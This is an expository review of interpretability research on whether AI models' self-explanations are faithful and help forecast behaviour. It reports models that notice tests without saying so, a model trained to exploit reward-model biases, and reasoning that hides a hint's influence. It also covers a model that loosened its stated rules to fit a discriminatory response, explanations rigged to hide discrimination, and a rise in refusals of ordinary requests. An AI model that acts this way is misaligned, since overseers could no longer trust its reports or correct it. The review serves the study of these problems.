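These checks are hardest for some of the most important uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They sampled 50 word-pieces from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

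No one can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use, rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a test would behave the same way. The results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it may not be a belief about being tested.

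In another experiment, the researchers already knew the cause of the model's odd behaviour. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. They mainly helped it connect a behaviour it had already found to what the model had learned about these biases.

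Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will treat such descriptions as testimony. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. A regulator who took this literally might treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof that nothing is wrong. In the more cautious technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

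### Decoders that answer questions

Researchers have also trained *activation oracles*, models that receive a model's internal state and answer a question about it. In one training example, the state comes from a conversation in which the assistant had been instructed to discuss quantum mechanics. The oracle must say how the assistant engages the user, and the researchers know the answer from the instruction. The training rewards correct answers about what the model does, so it is closer to forecasting behaviour than reconstructing a state is.

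The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained from their verbalizers did better than one trained directly from Claude Opus 4.6. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the words before a given state, often worked about as well. Rewording a question could move the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an irrelevant reason about making a brand name memorable. Because a question can suggest a plausible answer, made-up answers are harder to spot than false claims in an unprompted description.

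Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that future decoders will predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone steered it or swapped part of its state. Training decoders on the results of real interventions would reward correct causal claims, which reconstruction does not test. With a decoder that did this well, researchers could run fewer experiments, though they would still need some to check its forecasts on new cases.

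Demand for such tools is growing because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety sooner, including monitoring internal states. Lindsey writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy this monitoring.

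## Can an explanation pass one test and fail the other?

An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. The claim that the invented loan model approves homeowners supports good forecasts, but changing the ownership field has no effect. Conversely, some internal states strongly affect a model's answers but give little warning of its mistakes. Still, many researchers expect the two properties to go together, for a reason that sounds convincing:

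1. A faithful explanation describes how the model decides.
2. Someone who knows how the model decides can predict it better than someone who doesn't.
3. A faithful explanation should therefore improve a predictor's forecasts.

Levy and colleagues trace the link between explanation and forecasting to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who wrote about it in 1948. Mayne and colleagues base their test on this link. They compare a self-explanation to a LIME explanation written in words.

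### Faithful explanations that don't help

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give definitions that make this argument easier to check. One of them is *sufficiency*, which differs from the erasure test of the same name:

sufficiency = chance that another input the explanation applies to gets the same output

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "savannah" and the explanation is that the photo contains a zebra. Sufficiency is the share of other zebra photos that the classifier also labels "savannah".

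An explanation can have perfect sufficiency and be useless because it is too detailed. If an explanation highlights every word of a film review, it applies only to identical reviews, which will get the same verdict. It doesn't help anyone predict the verdict on a different review. A complete list of a network's weights is likewise faithful but useless to a human reader.

Other explanations apply to too few inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchor to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than $50,000. With a loose setting, Anchor produced a rule that covered 7,438 test records, and the model made the same prediction for 95 per cent of them. A stricter setting raised this to 98 per cent, but the new rule covered only 1,690 records, so it supports forecasts about fewer than a quarter as many people.

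A true explanation can also be incomplete. In another experiment, the target model gave each word in a film review a weight and added the weights up. For each review, the researchers highlighted the word with the largest weight, so the explanation was true by construction. Its estimated sufficiency was only 0.71, compared with 0.48 for highlighting the first word of every review. The most influential word often loses to all the others combined. (Both estimates are somewhat low, because an explanation that applies to only one review in the sample counts as a failure.)

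Readers may also misunderstand what an explanation means. A lender might approve anyone who has a high income or a house. For an applicant with both, the explanation "income" is true if it means that the income was enough for approval, but false if it means that the approval depended on it. A reader who assumes the second meaning will wrongly forecast a rejection if the applicant's income falls. Shanklin and colleagues argue that highlighting features doesn't settle which meaning is intended.

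An explanation's failure to improve predictions is therefore weak evidence that it is unfaithful. Testers can check whether the predictor is at fault by giving it an explanation they know to be true, as Mills and colleagues did.

### Good forecasts without a faithful explanation

It is even riskier to argue in the other direction, from good forecasts to a faithful explanation. The second measure that Dasgupta and colleagues define helps show why:

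consistency = chance that another input given the same explanation gets the same output

This equals the accuracy of a simple predictor that sees only the explanation and guesses each output as often as it occurs with that explanation. Suppose that 90 per cent of the photos explained by a zebra get the label "savannah" and the rest get "forest". A predictor that guesses "savannah" 90 per cent of the time and "forest" otherwise is right in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of cases. The best predictor always guesses "savannah" and is right in 90 per cent. The researchers show that the best predictor's error rate is always at least half the simple predictor's and never exceeds it.

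Consistency is thus a faithfulness measure that works as a forecasting score, but it doesn't depend on how the model reaches its output. An explanation method that gave a different code word for each output would have perfect consistency only because its explanations leak the output. SHAP, which divides a model's output among the features of the input, also has perfect consistency, because its contributions always add up to the output minus a fixed constant. A reader can therefore recover the output by addition, even if the contributions don't help forecast the output for a changed input.

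Such scores also depend on which inputs the tester uses. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They demonstrated the effect by splitting census records into two groups with different shares of high earners. For the same model, Anchor had the highest consistency of four explanation methods in one group (0.93), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89).

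Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a simplified account can always be made to fail by shifting the inputs towards the cases it gets wrong. Suppose forecasts from a simplified account make at most 1 more error per 100 than those from the full version on familiar inputs, but 40 more per 100 in one unusual region. If 20 per cent of the new inputs come from that region and the rest are like the familiar ones, the simplified account will make at least 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 extra errors per 100. Li's theorem is about explanations of patterns in data, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations of a model's workings.

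Good forecasts don't require an explanation. Levy and colleagues trained models to forecast a reasoning model's behaviour after seeing one prompt and the reasoning model's chain of thought and answer. The first task was to forecast how likely the reasoning model was to repeat its answer if it ran again. The second was to forecast how much less likely that answer would become if part of the prompt were missing. For training data, they ran the reasoning model 10 times on each prompt and, for the second task, 10 times on each shortened version. Each forecaster started as a copy of the reasoning model and learned to output a number without giving reasons.

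The researchers compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text. The table shows how well each one's forecasts ranked the cases when the target was Qwen3.5-2B. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random forecasts score about 0.

| Forecast | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
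| Chance of repeating the answer | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The trained forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the two large models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, needed. But the forecasters had been trained on many examples of the target model's behaviour, while the large models were given none, so it isn't clear how much of the difference would remain if all of them had the same examples.

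Levy and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their evidence is much better for forecasting repeated answers than for forecasting the effect of removing part of the prompt. When they trained forecasters without the chain of thought for another target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the score on the first task fell from 0.57 to 0.32, but the score on the second fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. On the second task, the forecaster seems to have learned mostly from the prompt and the answer.

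The forecasters' skill also carried over poorly to new kinds of question. When the researchers trained them on two datasets and tested them on a third, their scores for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. Brief extra training on the third dataset raised the scores to between 0.19 and 0.54. We would expect this if the forecasters had partly learned patterns specific to each dataset rather than a general account of why the model's answers vary.

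### When a changed input serves both tests

Removing part of a prompt is an intervention, but the shortened prompt is also a new input whose output a predictor can forecast. The two tests therefore overlap whenever the tester changes only the input. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight common measures of faithfulness and found that all of them can be written as comparisons between the model's outputs for the original input and for changed versions of it. One of them, *explanation infidelity*, directly scores forecasts:

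infidelity = average of (change implied by the explanation − actual change in output)²

For example, if an explanation gives income a weight of 2 points per $1,000, it implies that an applicant's score will fall by 10 points when income falls by $5,000. If the score actually falls by 7, the squared error is 9. This test calculates the forecast by multiplication, whereas other forecasting tests have a human or language model make it.

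The choice of inputs can still make the tests disagree. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants to hide that a model discriminates. The developer builds a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that methods like LIME and SHAP generate. These methods then produce explanations that show no discrimination, and intervention tests that also use artificial inputs can give those explanations high scores.

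Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which uses only real records. To predict the model's output for a record, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the other records most similar on those features, and uses the model's outputs for those records. AXE detected the false explanations every time, so a forecasting test caught a deception that an intervention test missed. But AXE can't reliably distinguish a cause from a close correlate. For the invented loan model, home ownership would score almost as well as income, because nearly all the applicants with enough income own homes.

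To get a clear contrast with forecasting, testers have to change something other than the input. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *explanatory faithfulness*, which researchers often test by changing the input, from *causal faithfulness*, which also requires the model's answer to depend on its written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful. Testing for causal faithfulness requires changing the reasoning while keeping the input the same. A predictor who studies only ordinary inputs and outputs may never see such a change, or a change to the model's internal state.

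### Editing a model's own working

In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written working. In each task, a model writes a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements as true or false and adding up the points for the true ones. If the researchers change one mark from true to false, the total should fall by that statement's points. In the other tasks, models checked claims by answering a list of questions, checked statements about tables by writing a query, and predicted a program's output by tracing its steps.

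The researchers edited the written reasoning of 12 open models, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes to introduce one, then asked each model for its answer again. The table shows averages of the models' individual scores.

| Task | Answer matched the original working | Answer matched the edited working | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
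| Checking statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues compare the first and last columns of results and conclude that the apparent faithfulness is fragile. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because matching twice is harder than matching once, even if editing makes no difference. The differences between the first two columns are more mixed. Editing the working lowered the match rate by about 15 points for claims and 16 for programs, but by only 6 for chemistry, and the rate rose for tables.

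The clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on the programming task. Its answer matched its original trace 74 per cent of the time but the edited trace only 17 per cent of the time. The program was still available to the model, which probably computed the output directly from it. A person who read the original trace could usually have forecast the answer, even if the trace did not cause it, because both came from the same program.

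In a further experiment, the researchers had eight models pass their working to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap between the first and last columns then fell below 3 points in most cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had often failed because they had trouble applying the rule. That seems plausible for chemistry, where the model has to add up points. But a model that uses the tool only has to copy the edited working, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answer depends on its working when it has no tool.

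Models can also become more consistent with their own working without depending on it more. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edits. After training, its answers on the claim-checking task matched its original working 93 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent. The share of cases in which its answers matched both the original and the edited working barely changed, going from 31 to 29 per cent.

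### Do tests of faithfulness recognise a true explanation?

Researchers usually have no independent way to check whether an explanation is true, so it is hard to know which test to trust. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, address this by changing the facts a model relies on. For instance, they make one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that the model answered "no" because Rihanna is a researcher is then true of the first version and false of the second.

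The researchers made these changes mostly by adding facts to the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves so that each one clearly stated the altered fact. They checked how often each of seven tests gave the true explanation a higher score than the false one. A random choice would be right half the time. The table gives the lowest and highest results across four tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One test, CC-SHAP, appears twice because it works on reasons written before or after the answer.

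| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Insert a word and check whether the explanation mentions it | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Plant mistakes in the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP: compare the words that influence the answer and the explanation (written after the answer) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
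| CC-SHAP, for reasoning written before the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 |

None of the tests was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest and did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. CC-SHAP's two highest scores came from a task about capital cities, where there were signs that the changes to the model's beliefs hadn't worked. On that task, the supposedly true explanations were often less natural to the altered model than the false ones.

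Simulatability's very low scores don't show that it rated the false explanations higher, because Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. The test scored each explanation on whether it changed a wrong forecast into a right one or the reverse. Both explanations about Rihanna imply the answer "no", so they usually got the same score. The scoring method also affected the results of the other tests. When the researchers replaced Qwen's reasoning with dots on the fact-checking task, the success rate was 0.82 if they measured changes in the answer's probability, but 0.01 if they recorded only whether the answer changed.

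The simulatability test also had the predictor forecast the answer that the explanation was about. A new question could easily have distinguished the two explanations. If the next question were whether Rihanna is a lawyer, one explanation would imply "yes" and the other "no", and the altered model's answer would show which was right. The result is a good reason to avoid this simple version of the test, but it is only weak evidence about tests that use new inputs.

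### Different explanations, same forecasts

Some explanations make the same predictions on all the available data. For example, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four factors and trained five kinds of model to predict them. All five had low error, but SHAP gave different explanations for them. The length of an applicant's credit history contributed 27.7 points in one model and 35.4 in another, and the models also differed on which factor mattered least. Li argues that the data can't show which explanation is right, and proposes using a set of equally predictive explanations instead of choosing one.

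That is a reasonable response for someone who wants to understand credit scores, but the disagreement may not matter to someone who wants to understand one particular model, since each explanation could be true of its own model. It is a problem when two explanations of the same model fit its known outputs equally well. The best remedy is to find an input for which they imply different outputs, such as the string ")(" for the small bracket networks.

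Sometimes two different explanations give the same forecast for every input. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they made 100 networks with different structures and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Apart from the networks' occasional errors, "it sorts the list" and "it counts duplicates" lead to the same forecast for every list.

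The difference did show up in the networks' internal states. Sun and Toneva measured how easily the states of one network could be converted into those of another, compared with other versions of the same network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting networks. Examining internal states can therefore answer some questions that no forecasting test can.

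Intervention tests don't always single out one mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this, such as checking for "either but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could be carrying out each step. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

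They also looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the whole task alone. They found 85, with an average of 536 possible interpretations each. Across many similar networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the network. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that larger models that do more tasks might be less ambiguous. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

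Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical response of accepting several explanations as long as they predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. This may be enough for a loan applicant who only wants to know what the model will decide, but an engineer who wants to change the model needs more. If a network finds duplicates by counting, an engineer who believes that it sorts will look for a sorted list to edit that doesn't exist.

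## What happens when models are trained to give explanations that forecast well?

Developers can train a model by rewarding it for explanations that lead to correct forecasts. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) took an early step in this direction in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. In their example of inconsistency, a model's explanation for why sparrows can fly is that all birds can, but its answer for penguins is that they can't. They trained models on synthetic examples with consistent explanations. Consistency improved by 10 per cent in relative terms on the four training datasets and by 4.5 per cent on seven others.

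Training could remove the contradiction about penguins in two ways. The model could learn to explain that most birds can fly, or it could learn to answer that penguins can fly too. Either change would make its explanation help people predict its answers more accurately.

### Counterfactual simulation training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts train a model's chain of thought on a forecasting test:

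1. They pair each question with a variant. In one version, they add a hint to the original question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the variant is the question without the hint. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. The target model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. A predictor reads the original question, reasoning and answer, then forecasts the answer to the variant. It also makes a forecast without the reasoning.
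4. If the forecast with the reasoning is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor gets it right. If the original reasoning hid the effect of a hint, the new version states it outright.
5. The target model learns to imitate the reasoning that worked and avoid the reasoning that failed. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, training minimizes this quantity:

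loss = −R × log(probability of the good example) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − probability of the bad example)

R is a weight that rises to 5 when the reasoning changed the predictor's forecast from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The training data also include some of the model's own answers to the variants, to keep those answers stable.

With hints, the predictor in effect has to detect whether the hint changed the answer. Accuracy is a poor score for this, because a predictor that never suspects the hint will be right whenever the hint had no effect. Hase and Potts instead combine two rates:

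recall = effects of the hint that the predictor detects ÷ all cases where the hint changed the answer

specificity = cases where the predictor correctly forecasts no effect ÷ all cases where the hint had no effect

score = √(recall × specificity)

Suppose a hint changes the answers to 30 of 100 questions. A predictor that always predicts no change is 70 per cent accurate but scores zero. A predictor that detects 24 of the 30 changes and wrongly predicts a change on 7 of the other 70 questions scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85 per cent.

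### Large gains on hints

Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. Those figures imply a gain of at least 57 points, more than the range above, so they may come from a different set of runs. Forecasts made without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

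In one case, a woman had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable. The prompt ended with the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" and noted the user's opinion, but it justified its answer by moral standards without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but then said it would answer "no" to match the user's view. A predictor can now tell that the model would answer "yes" if the prompt didn't include the user's opinion. The model still defers to the user, because the training rewards it for disclosing a hint's influence, not for resisting it.

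The skill carried over to new hints and subjects. After the smaller gpt-oss-20b was trained on hints in general-knowledge questions, its explanation score on medical exam questions rose from 25 to 72 per cent. Training usually changed accuracy on the tasks themselves by no more than a point or two. Prompting was much less effective than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

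Rewriting failed reasoning also worked better than only rewarding good reasoning the model happened to produce. Rewriting reached a score of 78 per cent in two hours, while rewards alone took more than ten. Rewards alone also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

Hints against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect, were much harder. Qwen3-235B's score on these hints rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent on hints in favour of an answer. The model did perfectly on the training examples, so it had apparently memorized them without learning anything it could apply to new ones.

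### Small gains on other questions

Hase and Potts filtered the variants that a language model wrote, keeping only questions on which the target model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer. This left plenty of room for the reasoning to help the predictor, but the gains were small. The reasoning's contribution to the predictor's accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday moral dilemmas and legal questions, forecasts improved because the model's answers had changed, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Forecasts didn't improve on general-knowledge questions.

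Another experiment suggests a reason. Hase and Potts put the hint in the variant instead of the original question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a hint it hadn't seen. The model guessed which hint to discuss. For example, it might write about a comment that marks the correct answer when the variant contained a professor's opinion. A model can't write a useful explanation if it doesn't know which part of the question will change, and variants written by a language model can change almost anything.

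Skill at one kind of variant also didn't transfer to the other. So the large gains seem to show that models can learn to report a familiar kind of influence, not that they have learned to explain themselves in general.

### Better descriptions or more predictable behaviour?

Forecasts can improve because a model describes itself better or because its behaviour has become easier to predict. Baseline forecasts made without the explanations help to distinguish these two causes.

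| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Explanations improve | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Behaviour becomes easier to predict | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Behaviour becomes harder to predict | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Testers need to report accuracy both with and without explanations, because neither accuracy with explanations nor the gain is enough on its own. Accuracy with explanations is 85 per cent in both the second and third rows, but the gain increased only in the second. In the last row, the gain tripled even though forecasts with explanations are no better than before training.

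The risk in the last row is real. Reasoning can correct a forecast only if the predictor would otherwise have been wrong, and with hints this mostly happens when the hint changed the answer. Giving these cases extra weight teaches the model to report when hints influence it, but also to follow them. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 can make a model follow hints more often. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models.

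*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model's explanations and behaviour separately. Llama 3.1 8B stated a rule for each category of request, such as those that might involve discrimination, and also responded to actual requests. Eight copies of the model, prompted with different moral outlooks, judged whether the responses followed the rules. Explanation training taught the model to state rules that fitted its responses, while behaviour training taught it to give responses that fitted its rules.

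Gemini 2.5 Flash then forecast whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the relevant rule. The accuracies with the rule are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | about 71% | −9% |
| Explanations | 73.2% | about 95% | 81% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | about 72% | −29% |

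Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without its rules, but the rules then misled Gemini more than before. Pres and colleagues think this is because the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them pushed it towards generally cautious behaviour, which Gemini could predict without reading the rules.

More predictable behaviour may be welcome. Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, although the model also refused 10 per cent of ordinary requests, up from 1 per cent. Someone who relies on a model may not care why it is easy to predict. But the training changes the model, so an investigator learns little about how the original behaves. Pres and colleagues also warn that such training could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

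One problem with explanation training is that a model can make its rules accurate by lowering its standards. In one case, a user asked for help identifying minority applicants who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against discriminatory content but offered to help. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule excluded only extreme material such as recipes for illegal explosives. The new rule doesn't contradict the response, but a reader could predict the response only by assuming that the model allows everything the rule doesn't prohibit.

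Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to its rules, and explanation training raised the share the model refused from 36 to 92 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from easier requests, because rules that exclude only extreme material lead to test requests that almost any model would refuse, such as one for instructions on engineering a deadly virus. Training explanations and behaviour together gave an NSG of 66 per cent and cut the success rate of harmful requests to 3.5 per cent, so developers may not have to choose between the two.

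### Keeping the behaviour fixed

Preventing the behaviour from changing makes it cleaner to test whether descriptions have improved. Pres and colleagues did this with imaginary named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. Llama learned to produce realistic flips for 100 coins but learned to state the odds for only half of them. The researchers then rewarded it for stating odds that matched its own flips on 40 of the others, and penalized changes to the flips. On the remaining ten coins, the match between its stated odds and its flips improved from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model that had learned the true odds of the other 90 coins scored 0.62.

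*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that such a penalty also affects which behaviour a model learns to explain. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using explanations that were correct for its behaviour before training. Even with the penalty, training changed the model's behaviour somewhat, but its explanations changed to match. On multiple-choice questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

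They also ran an intervention test, copying internal states between runs on different questions. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that training on forecasts can connect an explanation to the process behind the answer. But the task is narrow. A model can say what it would answer without a hint by solving the question again, which doesn't require knowing why the hint worked.

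Karvonen and colleagues recorded how the original models responded to thousands of edited prompts, most of them from real conversations. They then trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change the original model's behaviour. Since the correct answers were already fixed, the copies couldn't improve their scores by behaving differently. Their forecasts improved on new conversations and on hints, which weren't part of the training. On the new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same material.

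This training doesn't seem to have given the models any special access to themselves. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B forecast Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at forecasting Llama's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues had argued that self-explanations contain privileged knowledge, but their outside models hadn't been trained on the target model's behaviour. The advantage disappeared in this experiment, where the outside model had that training. However, the experiment tested yes/no forecasts rather than written explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain why earlier work on hints found an advantage with the same two models.

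Training models to write full explanations was less successful. When a user had stated an opinion, the original Qwen3-8B named it as a reason for its answer in only 1 per cent of cases. After training, the model named the opinion far more often, but it hadn't learned to tell when the opinion mattered. It named the opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and 82 per cent of those where it hadn't.

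Karvonen and colleagues also used the same recorded experiments to test tools that read a model's internal states. They gave Opus 4.8 access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, and none of them improved its forecasts. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour. The researchers suggest that training the tools on these experiments might help.

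### What does optimizing a score do to it?

Once developers train a model to raise a score, a high score may show only that the model has learned to satisfy that test. In the behaviour training by Pres and colleagues, for example, the Llama judges found responses increasingly consistent with the model's rules, while the rules became less useful to Gemini. In early versions of the training, models also tended to give "be safe" as their rule for everything. A lenient judge can find almost any response consistent with that rule, but it gives a reader little idea of what the model will refuse. To prevent such vague rules, the researchers had to ask for specific criteria and use several judges.

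In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) trained models to write explanations that depend on the same words in the question as their answers do. They used LIME to rank the words by their influence on the answer, ranked them again by their influence on the explanation, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. For each question, they generated five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest correlation to the one with the lowest. The table shows the average correlation on common-sense questions.

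| Model | Before training | Original model answers, trained model explains | Trained model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |

When each trained model explained the original model's answers, most of the improvement remained for the larger model, but almost all of it disappeared for the smaller one. The smaller model's explanations had therefore hardly become better descriptions of the original model.

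The gains also largely disappeared when the researchers measured influence with a method other than LIME. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models weren't exploiting LIME's quirks, because a second way of comparing the influence scores also improved. But both comparisons used LIME scores, so they would share its quirks. LIME and integrated gradients chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. An explanation that does well under LIME may therefore do no better under another method, and the researchers leave open whether it would be more helpful to users.

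The gains on hints are more convincing, because they extended to hints and subjects that weren't part of the training. But in the main experiments, Hase and Potts used the same predictor for training and testing, so some of the improvement could be specific to that predictor. A stricter test would use a different one, because the trained explanations in the study by Karvonen and colleagues helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. All these forecasting tests used language models as predictors, so we also don't yet know whether the trained explanations would improve people's forecasts.
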